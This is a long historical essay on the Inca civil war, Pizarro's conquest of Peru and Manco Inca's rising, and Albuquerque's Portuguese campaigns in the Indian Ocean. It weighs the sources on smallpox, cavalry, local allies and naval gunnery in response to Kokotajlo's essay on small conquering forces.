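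Huayna Capac died there between 1524 and 1528. According to the chronicler Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, who interviewed khipu keepers in Cuzco in the 1570s, the dying man chose his son Ninan Cuyochi if the omens were good, and otherwise another son, Huascar. The priests examined a llama's lungs and found the omens bad for both. They went back to ask for a third name, but Huayna Capac was dead. They then settled on Ninan Cuyochi, but found that he had died too. The story may have been embellished, but the Inca clearly had no agreed procedure for a case like this.

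According to Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War*, Huascar, who was 31 and already in Cuzco, took the throne, while Atahualpa remained in Quito. The brothers went to war. In April 1532 Atahualpa's generals Quizquiz and Chalcuchimac destroyed Huascar's army near Cuzco, captured him and killed his family. This gave Atahualpa the empire, along with many enemies inside it, including the Cañari of southern Ecuador, who had sided with Huascar and whom Atahualpa had massacred in revenge.

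### Did smallpox cause the war?

Smallpox may have reached Peru before Pizarro, killed Huayna Capac and so caused the civil war. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* gives this explanation, which is the usual one. If it is right, a European disease made Pizarro's conquest much easier. But the evidence is much weaker than it is for Mexico, where people wrote about the epidemic within months. The earliest testimony about Huayna Capac's illness dates from the 1540s, at least twelve years after his death.

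Cook (1999), in *El impacto de las enfermedades en el mundo andino del siglo XVI*, concludes that the disease was probably smallpox. He compares the main accounts:

| Account | Date | Illness reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khipu keepers who answered a Spanish governor's questions | Early 1540s | Smallpox |
| Juan de Betanzos, a Spaniard married to an Inca princess | Early 1550s | "Mange and leprosy", with loss of reason |
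| Pedro de Cieza de León, a soldier | Early 1550s | Smallpox, with more than 200,000 dead |
| Pedro Pizarro, who took part in the conquest | About 1571 | Smallpox |
| Sarmiento de Gamboa | 1570s | Fevers, though others said smallpox and measles |
| Miguel Cabello de Balboa, a priest | About 1586 | Fevers |
| Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of an Inca noblewoman | 1609 | A chill after bathing in a lake, then fever |

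Cook thinks Betanzos was translating a Quechua description of smallpox into the nearest diseases he knew. Cook also suggests that the virus could have travelled from the isthmus of Panama, which Spaniards had occupied since 1514, on Andean trading rafts. These rafts carried twenty people or more and sailed long distances up the coast.

The seven accounts are not all independent. Cook himself suspects heavy borrowing between Sarmiento and Cabello de Balboa because their accounts are so alike, and the khipu keepers' testimony survives only in a compilation of 1608. Cook's estimate that 30 to 50% of the Andean population died is also far above Cieza's figure of 200,000 dead, which would be about 2% of the empire's population.

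*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez 2013) calls the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 thin and contradictory. McCaa is unlikely to have wanted to play down epidemics, since he defended the reality of the Mexican catastrophe.

Kiracofe and Marr (2002), in *The Great Andean Epidemic of 1524-5*, propose that the epidemic was bartonellosis, a disease native to the Andes and carried by sand flies. It begins with fever and severe anaemia, and can later cover the skin in wart-like growths. An outbreak near Lima killed 8,000 railway workers in 1871. Past epidemics struck marching armies and labourers on public works, and Huayna Capac had large numbers of both.

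Their best evidence is a disease that killed as many as 60 of Pizarro's men on the coast of Ecuador in 1531. An eyewitness described warts full of blood, which fits bartonellosis, but a later Spanish writer called it a kind of smallpox. If Spaniards could mistake a disease in their own camp for smallpox, they could easily make the same mistake when listening to Quechua speakers, who used one term for both smallpox and measles.

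Bartonellosis is an imperfect explanation too. Kiracofe and Marr say that people who live with the disease acquire some resistance, which would explain why the local population stayed healthy in 1531. But that makes it less clear why a native disease would suddenly kill so many of the ruler's relatives in Cuzco. In 1967 the historian Alfred Crosby called smallpox "the best guess", and that still seems about right. Kiracofe and Marr show that later writers stated this guess as fact without new evidence.

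If smallpox killed Huayna Capac, the Spanish presence in the Americas had helped to weaken the Inca, whereas if a native disease killed him, Pizarro was lucky in his timing. Either way, the emperor's death led to war because the Inca had no succession rule. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that disease helped Pizarro mainly by starting that war and reducing the number of soldiers he faced, which is reasonable if disease did kill Huayna Capac.

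### The ambush at Cajamarca

In the autumn of 1532, Pizarro left a small settlement on the coast and climbed into the Andes with 62 horsemen, 106 men on foot, about a dozen guns and four small cannon. *El uso táctico de las armas de fuego en las guerras civiles* (Espino López 2012) cites Cieza's account that some of the men grumbled that they should have waited on the plains, because horses were little use in the mountains. They had reason to worry, since Inca troops could have attacked them in any of several narrow passes.

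Atahualpa, who was camped near the town of Cajamarca on his way to Cuzco for his coronation, let them come. Macmillan says Atahualpa meant to trap them, take their horses and ablest men for his own army, and kill the rest. Kim MacQuarrie, who has written a history of the conquest, suggests in World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* that he was probably curious. Adam Herring, a specialist in pre-Columbian art at Southern Methodist University, thinks the Inca were overconfident. These explanations are compatible, since a ruler with an army at hand might well find so few strangers more interesting than dangerous. But the account of his plan to trap them comes from Spaniards, who had reason to present their own ambush as self-defence.

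Atahualpa also knew nothing about the fall of the Aztec Empire. Pizarro knew Cortés's story of seizing Moctezuma, which gave him a plan whether or not it was accurate.

The Spaniards reached Cajamarca on 15 November and found it almost empty. Pizarro sent riders to Atahualpa's camp to invite him to a meeting in the main square. During the night Pizarro hid his men in the long buildings around the square, with the horses ready behind the doorways.

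Atahualpa came late the next day. He left most of his army outside the town and entered on a litter, with 3,000 to 8,000 attendants who carried few weapons or none. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, spoke to him through an interpreter and handed him a religious book, which Atahualpa dropped. Brown University's *Francisco Xérez, Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú* describes how Pizarro then signalled to his men. Xérez was Pizarro's secretary and was there. The dropped book gave the Spaniards an excuse to attack, because they could say Atahualpa had insulted the Christian faith.

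The cannon fired into the crowd, and the horsemen charged out of the buildings. The attendants had no room to form ranks and few ways out of the square. Pizarro and some of the foot soldiers fought their way to the litter and pulled Atahualpa down. By nightfall 2,000 to 3,000 of his people were dead. The Spaniards lost one enslaved man and recorded only Pizarro as wounded. The army outside the town fled without a battle.

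At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards massacred a largely unarmed crowd in an enclosed space and captured the one person who could have given orders to the 40,000 Inca soldiers. They did not defeat those soldiers in battle, so Cajamarca is strong evidence for the power of surprise but weak evidence of how the Spaniards would have done in an open fight.

### Eight months of orders from a prisoner

Atahualpa soon realised that the Spaniards wanted gold, and he offered to fill a room with it in exchange for his freedom. While his subjects collected the ransom, he told his generals not to attack. They had good reasons to obey, since an attack would probably have got him killed, they owed him their positions, and nobody else could claim the throne without reopening the war. Atahualpa also feared that the Spaniards might prefer Huascar, so he sent orders to have Huascar killed, and his men carried them out.

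Quizquiz, who held Cuzco with a large army, let a few Spaniards enter the city and strip gold from its main temple. Pizarro's brother Hernando travelled down the coast to the shrine of Pachacamac to collect more. Chalcuchimac came to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards took him prisoner too. Meanwhile, Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro arrived with reinforcements that nearly doubled the Spanish force.

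The evidence for rule through a captive is much better for Peru than for Mexico. Besides Xérez's account, *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* (Markham, 1970) includes a letter by Hernando Pizarro, a report on the journey to Pachacamac and the list of ransom shares. The writers shared an interest in looking good, but they could hardly have invented eight months of ransom deliveries.

The arrangement ended on 26 July 1533, when the Spaniards executed Atahualpa even though he had paid his ransom. His generals then fought them. His captivity had given the invaders money, information and time, and news of the gold brought more Spaniards to Peru from all over the Americas.

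### What a cavalry charge could do

Inca infantry fought in close formation with clubs and axes, many of them about three feet long. Slingers, archers and javelin throwers went in front. A rider with a lance could strike a foot soldier before the soldier's club could reach him. European infantry stopped cavalry by holding dense rows of pikes, which horses would not run onto. Inca armies had hardwood spears, but according to World History Encyclopedia, they launched them with spear-throwers. The men had also never trained to stand still in front of a charging horse. Once the front rank broke, the rest had to run, and a horseman could easily catch them.

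According to HistoryNet, seventy Spanish riders swam their horses across a river in the Yucay valley, north of Cuzco, in 1536 while under attack from slingers, and drove the slingers off. They then rode through the valley, which was full of enemy troops, to search the town of Calca. They stayed there for three days in full view of an army that vastly outnumbered them, and rode back to Cuzco when a messenger recalled them. On horseback, the Spaniards could attack, pull back, attack again somewhere else and carry news faster than the enemy could surround them, which foot soldiers could not have done.

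Guns mattered much less in these years. Espino López notes that the Spaniards had very few of them at first, that most of their cannon were light, and that a gunner needed two to five minutes for each shot. He considers indigenous fighters the most important instrument of the conquest, so he thinks it is excessive to call the horse its tank, as the historian John Hemming did. That is a fair warning against explaining everything by horses, but it doesn't explain what happened at Calca, where the riders had no large allied army with them.

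The advantage disappeared on steep or broken ground. In November 1533, Inca troops ambushed a Spanish advance party in the Vilcaconga pass, near Cuzco, killing six men and wounding 17. The Jesuit writer Bernabé Cobo said that a slingstone could kill a horse and sometimes its rider, and he had seen one break an old sword in two at about 30 yards.

The Inca learned from such fights. *Inca Warfare* (How to Peru) describes how they fought where horses could not run or changed the ground to stop them. Warriors let the Spaniards enter a gorge, then attacked from above with boulders, slings and arrows. Around Cuzco they dug pits in the farming terraces, broke aqueducts to flood the level ground and blocked streets with wicker barricades. They also took up the bolas, three stones on cords that hunters used on deer, to tangle horses' legs.

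The military historian Ian Heath, quoted in *How to Peru*, calls these changes largely defensive, which was their weakness. The Incas could now close a mountain road for months, but to drive the Spaniards out of Cuzco or Lima, they had to attack on ground where the Spaniards could still fight on horseback.

### Enemies of the Inca

Pizarro reached Cajamarca without an Andean army but gathered one on the way to Cuzco. Atahualpa's death made the Spaniards useful to those who had lost the civil war. The Cañari joined them, as did the Chachapoya, a northern highland people whom the Inca had conquered only a few generations before. By one estimate, the force that took Cuzco in November 1533 had 250 to 300 Spaniards and more than 40,000 Andean allies, though the number of allies is very uncertain.

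The Huanca of the Jauja valley, in the central highlands, gave the Spanish supplies as well as soldiers. Around 1560 their lords gave the Spanish courts lists, taken from their khipus, of the food, cloth, carriers and fighting men they had provided since 1532. Like Tlaxcala's nobles, the lords wanted rewards, but they provided itemised accounts, which the Spanish chroniclers did not. Espino López says the chronicles almost never show an Andean ally as the equal of a European soldier.

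Many of the new allies were Inca. Huascar's relatives in Cuzco saw the Spaniards as a way to get rid of Atahualpa's generals. One of these relatives was Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac, whom Pizarro made ruler late in 1533. Manco fought beside Spanish troops against Quizquiz and learned how the Spanish cavalry worked. He probably believed he was restoring his family to power with the help of dangerous mercenaries.

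### Manco Inca's rising

The Spaniards soon showed Manco that they did not mean to serve him. They demanded more gold, and Gonzalo Pizarro, another of Francisco's brothers, took Manco's wife. In the spring of 1536 Hernando Pizarro allowed Manco to leave Cuzco, and Manco called up an army. He planned simultaneous attacks on Cuzco and Lima, Francisco Pizarro's new capital on the coast. HistoryNet reports that neither the Spaniards nor their Andean spies had noticed him preparing a revolt on this scale.

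Manco may have lost his best chance by waiting. When his troops first appeared above Cuzco, the seventy riders were still at Calca, and Hernando had 126 men and about ten horses. Villac Umu, the high priest, wanted to attack immediately. Manco knew what cavalry could do and insisted on waiting for every contingent. By the time he attacked, on 6 May, he had between 100,000 and 200,000 warriors, but the riders had returned. The garrison then had 196 Spaniards, 86 of them mounted, along with some African and Morisco slaves and about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari.

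The attackers seized Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above the city, and drove the garrison back to two buildings on the main square. The attackers also heated slingstones in fires, wrapped them in cotton and shot them onto the thatched roofs, and most of the city burned. The roof over Hernando's men survived, apparently because African slaves put out the flames while stones fell around them. Andean allies rescued a party of horsemen after warriors toppled a wall onto them.

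To retake Sacsayhuaman, the Spaniards attacked at night, when the Inca preferred not to fight. The fortress had no spring, and after two days the defenders had run out of water, stones and arrows. Juan Pizarro, who had led the riders at Calca, died in the fighting. By this point the rising had killed about 35 Spaniards and between 2,000 and 4,000 people on the Inca side, as well as an uncounted number of the garrison's allies.

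The siege of Cuzco is perhaps the best evidence in this history for the strength of a small force. The garrison had two or three Andean allies for every Spaniard, whereas Cortés had at least eighty for every Spaniard at Tenochtitlan. Even if the sources missed many helpers and doubled the size of Manco's army, the garrison was heavily outnumbered. But the men in Cuzco were defending stone buildings and only had to survive until help came, which is much easier than conquering a country.

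### The relief columns and the dead of Lima

Francisco Pizarro sent help from Lima, but most of it never arrived. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui trapped four columns in the gorges of the central highlands and destroyed them with boulders and slings. He probably killed nearly 200 Spaniards, more than the whole Spanish force at Cajamarca. These battles took place three and a half years after the Inca first faced cavalry in the square at Cajamarca, and they count against the claim that the Inca could not beat Europeans.

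Quizo marched on Lima in August. Fertur Travel, a tour company, says he had 50,000 warriors and the siege lasted six days. Lima stands on flat coastal ground, and in the traditional account Spanish horsemen charged out and routed the attackers. But according to Coconote's summary of a 2007 television film, the siege consisted of small skirmishes, with Andeans fighting on both sides. Pizarro's most important help seems to have come from Huaylas, a highland province north of the city. Its ruler, Contarhuacho, was the mother of the Inca princess with whom Pizarro had children, and she sent warriors to defend him.

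A cemetery at Puruchuco, about seven miles from the centre of Lima, may hold some of the dead. The archaeologist Guillermo Cock found more than 70 bodies there, hastily buried in shallow graves. Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010), in *Violence and weapon-related trauma at Puruchuco-Huaquerones, Peru*, studied injuries on skeletons from this cemetery and a neighbouring one. They examined 258 individuals buried between 1470 and 1540, according to The History Blog's *Incas slaughtered without swords* (2010).

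Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* describes five people whose wounds probably came from European weapons. One man's skull had two holes and spreading fractures that fit a shot from an early gun. Another skull had three small rectangular holes, like those that steel spikes left in skulls from an English battlefield of 1461. Other skeletons had head and body fractures that look like damage from Andean clubs and maces. World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* adds that the team was surprised to find no sword wounds.

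Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, takes the mixture as a sign that Andean people did much of the killing on the Spanish side. This reading is good and fits what we know about Huaylas, but the bones alone can't prove it. Murphy (2007), in *Grave Analysis*, says only that the violent deaths were probably from the siege. Some of the dead may have died in fighting between Andean groups at another time. A lance or sword can also kill without touching bone, while a mace nearly always leaves a fracture, so a count based on skeletons will tend to miss more of the deaths from European weapons. Five cases are also too few to estimate what share of the killing the Spaniards did.

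### Why the siege of Cuzco ended

Manco's soldiers were farmers and herders doing temporary service. As the siege went on, more of them had to go home to plant, and after Sacsayhuaman fell they had less reason to stay. Quizo died in the failed attack on Lima, so no army came up from the coast to join them.

At Ollantaytambo, a steep terraced stronghold northwest of Cuzco, Manco beat off an attack by Hernando Pizarro, partly by flooding the plain under the Spanish horses. According to *Siege of Cusco*, he then prepared a new assault on the city, but a Spanish cavalry patrol ran into his troops by chance. The garrison attacked them that night and inflicted heavy losses. Manco gave up the siege in March 1537.

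*The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022) says that the city held out until reinforcements arrived from across the Americas. Almagro was also returning from an expedition to Chile with several hundred men. So the Spaniards in Cusco survived partly by their own fighting and partly because Spaniards elsewhere could send more people. Manco could not replace his losses in the same way.

A point of no return for the Inca in the spring of 1537 fits the evidence better than one in 1532, when Pizarro captured Atahualpa. If Manco had attacked Cuzco while the riders were away, he could well have wiped out the garrison, and Lima would then have been in great danger. Spaniards would very likely have tried again, since news of the gold had spread through the Indies, but they would have faced an Inca state with a single ruler and three years' experience of fighting cavalry.

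### The Spaniards' civil wars, and Vilcabamba

Almagro believed Cuzco belonged to his share of the conquest, and in April 1537 he took it from Hernando and Gonzalo Pizarro. Hernando defeated him the next year and had him executed. Almagro's followers murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541, and a royal governor defeated them and executed Almagro's son in 1542. Then Gonzalo Pizarro rebelled against the Crown over new limits on encomiendas, grants that gave a Spaniard the tribute and labour of an indigenous community. His side killed the viceroy in 1546. Espino López dates these wars from 1537 to 1554.

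The Spanish kept Peru despite fighting each other, partly because the fighting began just after Manco's large army had gone home. The Inca were also divided. Manco's half-brother Paullu sided with Almagro, who made him ruler in Manco's place, and Paullu later worked with the Pizarros. Andean auxiliaries marched with the Spanish armies, and peoples like the Cañari had nothing to gain from Manco's return.

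The Spaniards were fighting over who would rule Peru, and none of the factions proposed to leave. Beaten soldiers usually joined the winner or looked for another expedition, so the Spaniards lost far fewer men in each war than they would have lost in a defeat by Manco. The wars also brought in better weapons. At Huarina in 1547, Gonzalo's field commander Francisco de Carvajal won with well-trained infantry who had several guns each. The Spaniards could not have had such firepower in the first years of the conquest. The infighting still helped Manco by giving him time to establish himself somewhere the Spaniards had trouble reaching.

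Manco's refuge was Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains northwest of Cuzco. Gonzalo Pizarro sacked it in 1539, but Manco escaped and returned. He sheltered some of Almagro's defeated followers, and in 1544 they stabbed him to death, apparently hoping for a pardon. His sons ruled after him. World History Encyclopedia calls the period a 36-year guerrilla war, though much of it was quiet and the two sides exchanged envoys. The Spaniards persuaded one son, Sayri Tupac, to leave Vilcabamba in exchange for estates. His brother Titu Cusi stayed and negotiated.

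Vilcabamba survived partly because horses were of little use in its terrain. But it never threatened Cuzco again, and by the 1560s most Andean communities were paying tribute to Spaniards. In 1572 the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army that captured Vilcabamba's last ruler, Tupac Amaru. Toledo had him beheaded by a Cañari executioner in the main square of Cuzco.

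## The Indian Ocean ports: taken, held and lost

In Mexico and Peru the Spaniards fought people who had never faced horses or guns, but the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean fought people who had steel swords and gunpowder. These opponents had also lived with smallpox for centuries, so no epidemic helped the Portuguese conquer them. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) remark in *Arms and the Asian* that Pizarro's 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, which came to rule most of India later in the century.

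The Portuguese wanted harbours, and they took several with one or two thousand men at a time. Kokotajlo stresses that plague and civil war had no part in Albuquerque's success. He is right about plague, but local quarrels helped the Portuguese at almost every port they took.

### The trade and the plan

Trade across the ocean followed the monsoon, which blows from the southwest in summer and from the northeast in winter. Merchants sailed out with one wind and home with the other. While they waited for the wind to change, they traded in ports such as Calicut on the Malabar coast of southwestern India, Cambay in Gujarat, Hormuz and Aden. Malacca, on the strait between the Malay Peninsula and Sumatra, was where the winds of the Indian Ocean met those of the China Sea, so merchants from both sides exchanged cargoes there.

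The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, describes something close to a free market. Port rulers lived on customs duties, welcomed all traders and let foreign merchants govern their own communities. The trade also mattered to states far inland. The sultanate of Bijapur and the Hindu kingdom of Vijayanagara fought each other with cavalry, and their best horses came by sea from Arabia and Persia, so anyone who held the right ports could decide which army got them. *Coastal Gujarat on the Eve of Portuguese Arrival* (2014) puts Hormuz's exports to India at about a thousand horses in 1516–17, and twice that by mid-century.

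Vasco da Gama reached Calicut in 1498. The Portuguese could have traded peacefully, but force looked more profitable. According to Macmillan, Asian buyers found European goods crude and unattractive. The Portuguese also noticed that most merchant ships carried no cannon, and the Chinese fleets that had once visited these waters had long since withdrawn.

Albuquerque planned to hold the chokepoints of the Indian Ocean trade. A fort at Aden would close the Red Sea, through which spices reached Cairo and Venice. One at Hormuz would close the Persian Gulf, and one at Malacca would control the route to China and the Spice Islands. Francisco de Almeida, the first viceroy, preferred to rely on his fleet and keep as few forts as possible. Albuquerque, who succeeded him in 1509, thought that a fleet half a year's sail from Lisbon could not last without harbours to supply food, money and repairs.

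### Cochin's quarrel with Calicut

The Portuguese got their first base by taking sides in a local rivalry. The ruler of Calicut, the Zamorin, was overlord of several smaller ports, including Cochin. Muslim merchants brought him much of his revenue, so he had no reason to expel them to please the Portuguese. In 1500 a crowd in Calicut killed about fifty Portuguese. Their commander, Pedro Álvares Cabral, bombarded the city and sailed on to Cochin, whose raja had pepper to sell and resented paying tribute to the Zamorin. In 1503 the raja let the Portuguese build a fort.

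The next year the Zamorin invaded with an army that Portuguese writers put in the tens of thousands. Duarte Pacheco Pereira held the fords and channels around Cochin for months with about 150 Portuguese, a few ships and the raja's troops. The Portuguese replaced the Zamorin as the raja's overlord, though the raja may not have seen it that way at first.

Some Portuguese suspected that their allies were using them. *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* prints a letter whose writer asks the king of Portugal why he is at war with Calicut at all. The writer blames the influence of the kings of Cochin and Cannanore, another Malabar port, along with Portuguese officials. The complaint is partisan, but Cochin did gain more than anyone from a Portuguese war with Calicut.

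### Chaul and Diu

The Mamluk sultans of Egypt sent a fleet to India under Amir Husain to protect their taxes on the spices that came up the Red Sea. Malik Ayaz, a shipowner who governed the port of Diu for the sultan of Gujarat, joined him. In March 1508, ten years after da Gama reached India, they defeated a Portuguese squadron at Chaul, killing its commander, the viceroy's son Lourenço de Almeida, and sinking his ship. According to one contemporary account, the Portuguese were short of gunpowder, and Ayaz's men used a heavy gun to hole the ship at the waterline, as the Portuguese did to others.

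Almeida took his revenge by winning a battle off Diu in February 1509. Albuquerque had already arrived with orders to replace him, but Almeida refused to hand over command until he had fought.

Some historians attribute the Mamluk defeat to bad seamanship, but Subrahmanyam and Parker argue from contemporary sources that the allies from Diu abandoned the Mamluks and the Portuguese then picked off the remaining ships. The partners had been at odds since Chaul. According to *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, Husain had wanted to send the captured Portuguese to Cairo as proof of his victory, but Ayaz kept them and treated them well. Ayaz was probably preparing to live beside the Portuguese after the Mamluks went home. The coalition the Portuguese beat at Diu was therefore divided, whereas its members had been cooperating when it defeated them a year earlier.

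### Goa

Goa belonged to Bijapur. Early in 1510, Timoji, a privateer in the service of Vijayanagara, urged Albuquerque to attack it. Timoji claimed to have been born there and to have fled when Bijapur's dynasty took it. They captured the town easily with about 1,600 Portuguese and 2,000 of Timoji's men, along with Malabar soldiers and slaves who fought for the Portuguese. In May a large army from Bijapur drove them out. The monsoon then closed the river mouth and trapped the fleet in the river until August, with its crews hungry and under fire.

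Albuquerque returned in November with 34 ships and about 1,700 Portuguese. A boy, Ismail Adil Shah, had just inherited Bijapur, and its main army had gone inland. The garrison still had 8,000 to 10,000 men and perhaps 200 cannon. The Portuguese stormed the town on 25 November. An Italian who took part said the attackers killed about 2,000 of those who resisted, nearly all of them Turks and renegade Christians. Other accounts put the dead above 6,000.

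Kokotajlo wonders why local rulers did not play the conquerors off against each other, as the conquerors did to them. At Goa in 1512, a general from Bijapur came close to doing this. Rasul Khan arrived to take over the army outside the town, but the officer in command, Fulad Khan, refused to obey him. Rasul Khan asked the Portuguese for help against Fulad Khan, and Diogo Mendes, who commanded Goa while Albuquerque was away, agreed. With Portuguese help, Rasul Khan took the fort of Banastarim, and from there he demanded that Goa surrender. The town was short of food but held out until Albuquerque returned and recaptured the fort with about 4,000 men.

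### Malacca

Malacca had more than 100,000 people and a waterfront said to be nine miles long, but no proper walls. One contemporary described stockades full of cannon, but another said that most of the artillery resembled muskets and that the city lacked gunners and powder.

Albuquerque arrived at Malacca in 1511 and demanded, among other things, that Sultan Mahmud pay for a Portuguese fortress in the city. The sultan refused, even after a bombardment from the ships, so 1,500 Portuguese and about 800 Chinese and Indian allies stormed the stockade, and the inhabitants fled. The Chinese merchants had their own grievance against the sultan, who had been holding their junks in port.

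The Portuguese put up a timber fort within a month and then a stone one, for which they tore down houses and mosques. One soldier recalled that he and the others carried the stones on their backs. The stone fort, A Famosa, was still part of the city's defences 130 years later.

### Hormuz, Aden and the date of 1513

Hormuz was a barren island that depended on trade. When Albuquerque first arrived in 1507 and demanded tribute, the king's minister, Khwaja Attar, advised him to pay. *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* reports that the rest of the council protested that it would be shameful to pay for fear of six ships with fewer than a thousand men. The king fought, lost his fleet and agreed to pay. But several of Albuquerque's captains, who were tired of building a fort when they could be taking prizes, sailed away, and early in 1508 he had to abandon Hormuz.

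Albuquerque returned to Hormuz in 1515. By then a faction at court controlled the young king through a new strongman. The Portuguese killed the strongman, finished the fort and left the king on his throne as a tributary.

Albuquerque had not completed his plan by 1513, contrary to Kokotajlo's account. He did not secure Hormuz until 1515, and he never took Aden. He attacked Aden in March 1513, but the scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men and he withdrew the same day. He had also failed at Calicut in January 1510. There the Portuguese burned the Zamorin's palace, scattered to loot it and lost their marshal, Fernando Coutinho, along with many of his men. Albuquerque was badly wounded. He got a fort at Calicut in 1513 by treaty with a new Zamorin.

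| Place and date | Portuguese force | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochin, 1504 | About 150 men | The raja's troops | Held against Calicut |
| Hormuz, 1507 | 6 ships, under 1,000 men | None | Tribute agreed, fort abandoned within months |
| Diu, 1509 | 18 ships | Malabar soldiers | Victory at sea, no port gained |
| Calicut, January 1510 | Two commanders' fleets | Cochin | Failure |
| Goa, November 1510 | About 1,700 men | Timoji, mainly at the first capture | Captured for good |
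| Malacca, 1511 | 1,500 men | About 800 Chinese and Indians | Captured |
| Aden, 1513 | About 1,700 men | Several hundred Malabar soldiers | Failure |
| Hormuz, 1515 | About 1,500 men | About 700 Malabar soldiers | Fort built, king kept as tributary |

Most of these figures go back to Portuguese writers. Hormuz in 1507 is the one gain the Portuguese made without local help, and it lasted only a few months.

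The network kept growing long after Albuquerque's death in 1515. Scroll.in's *A historian re-examines India's past through its relationship with the Indian Ocean* lists Colombo in 1518, Vasai in 1533, Diu in 1535 and Daman in 1559, and counts about fifty ports by the 1560s. The Portuguese gained Diu, which Almeida's victory had not won them, because Gujarat's sultan wanted their help against the Mughals. They took half a century to assemble the network, and it never included the fort at Aden that would have closed the Red Sea.

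### Hulls, guns and forts

Sharman finds three reasons why European ships usually beat Asian ones in open water. The European ships carried cannon heavy enough to hole an enemy at the waterline. Their hulls, built strong for the North Atlantic, could withstand the lighter guns that Asian ships carried to kill crews. Their rigging let them sail closer to the wind, so a captain could often choose when to fight and when to leave.

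These advantages worked together. In 1500 King Manuel ordered Cabral to avoid close quarters if he could and to make hostile ships surrender by artillery alone. That way a smaller crew could fight a larger one without being boarded. In 1502 a Portuguese fleet of five caravels, three carracks and ten smaller merchantmen met about twenty large and seventy small Indian ships off the Malabar coast. Its commander, Vicente Sodré, sent the caravels through the Indian fleet in a line, with the carracks behind. Each caravel had only thirty men but carried four heavy guns low in the hull, six lighter ones above and ten small breech-loaders. The gunners had measured their powder into bags beforehand so they could reload fast. They aimed the big guns at the waterline and the small ones at masts and men. The ships then turned and sailed through again. The Indian ships also had many guns, but all were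 small.

The advantage shrank close to shore and in rivers, where deep ships could not manoeuvre and oared boats could get near them. It also depended on gunpowder, as Lourenço de Almeida found at Chaul. The gap in guns narrowed quickly, though hulls and gunnery at sea took longer to copy than cannon. Almeida warned the king that Diu had Venetians, plenty of timber and metal, and excellent craftsmen. In 1513 Albuquerque wrote that Goa made better iron guns than Germany, and complained that his enemies had changed their artillery and fortresses to match his. By 1600 perhaps 5,000 Christian renegades were working for Indian rulers.

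The Portuguese had much less of an advantage on land than at sea. De Jesus, in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, criticizes most studies for inferring Portuguese superiority from naval battles and neglecting the fighting ashore. Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*, the volume containing his chapter, says that any advantage the Portuguese had in western India did not let them take and hold large territories. Their defeats in Morocco, in Kandy in the hills of Ceylon, and on the Chinese coast also suggest that their advantage on land was limited.

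The Portuguese could hold a fort on the water. An army without ships could surround it by land but could not starve it, because they brought in food, powder and men by sea. The besiegers had to feed tens of thousands of men in one place. A Famosa was an old-fashioned castle with vertical walls, but it was strong enough to hold off most local rulers.

An attacker therefore needed an army and a fleet that would act together. In 1538 the Ottomans sent the largest Indian Ocean expedition of the century to Gujarat, where its troops joined a local army in besieging Diu. The Ottoman and Gujarati commanders distrusted each other, and the fleet left without taking the fort.

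### Could only the Portuguese sail against the monsoon?

One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that the Portuguese had a larger advantage in the lateen, a triangular sail that works well against the wind and that sailors in the Indian Ocean supposedly lacked. If so, local navies would have been stuck at one end of the ocean for half the year while the Portuguese sailed where they liked.

Better rigging could help a Portuguese captain win a battle, but it could not free him from the monsoon. In 1498 da Gama crossed from East Africa to Calicut with the monsoon in less than a month. Returning in the wrong season took him about three months, and scurvy killed so many of his men that he burned one of his ships for lack of a crew. Later fleets from Lisbon timed their voyages to the monsoon, as everyone else did. The monsoon trapped Albuquerque at Goa in 1510, and in 1511 contrary winds turned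 him back from a voyage towards the Red Sea, after which he went to Malacca. Historians disagree about how common lateen sails were in these waters before 1498, but the big Portuguese carracks carried mostly square sails, and they depended on the seasons either way.

### The cartaz

In 1501 King Manuel declared himself lord of the conquest, navigation and commerce of Ethiopia, Arabia, Persia and India. His officials used the claim to raise revenue through the cartaz, a pass that every merchant ship had to buy. The Portuguese could plunder, seize or sink a ship that sailed without one. The pass was cheap, but it usually required the ship to call at a Portuguese port and pay duty there, and its conditions reserved the most valuable spices for the Crown.

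Sharman calls this a protection racket, following the historian Michael Pearson. The Portuguese created a new danger to shipping and then sold protection from it.

Merchants could evade the cartaz racket because a few dozen warships could not watch a whole ocean. The Mappilas, Muslim merchants of the Malabar coast, armed their ships with guns and went on trading with Gujarat, the Maldives and the Red Sea. In the second half of the century the sultans of Aceh, in northern Sumatra, built a fleet and sent spices through the Maldives to Ottoman ports. Portuguese captains did not always act when they found an offender. The letter about the war with Calicut describes a ship from Jeddah, the port of Mecca, arriving in sight of the Portuguese, who did not dare attack it. Singh (2017) concludes that the cartaz was never an absolute weapon, because Asian merchants knew how to get round it.

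According to Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, the Portuguese never controlled much more than half of the spice trade to Europe. That share fell well short of the monopoly they had planned, but it was large for so small a kingdom, and in 1518 the king earned more from spices than from the whole of Portugal. In time the Portuguese settled for carrying Asian goods between Asian ports, much as earlier merchants had done.

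### Supremacy by default?

In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman argues that European expansion was "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". In his view, the Portuguese lasted because the great Asian states did not care enough about the sea to remove them.

He points out that Ming China sent fleets with as many as 26,000 soldiers and sailors as far as Arabia and East Africa between 1405 and 1433, and that Japan moved more than 100,000 men to Korea in the 1590s. No European state could send so many people overseas until the nineteenth century. He argues that Asian rulers could have built ocean-going navies but left the ocean to others because their power and revenue came from land. One Gujarati ruler said that wars at sea were merchants' affairs and did not affect the prestige of kings. The Mughals found it cheaper to pay the Europeans off than to build a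 fleet against them.

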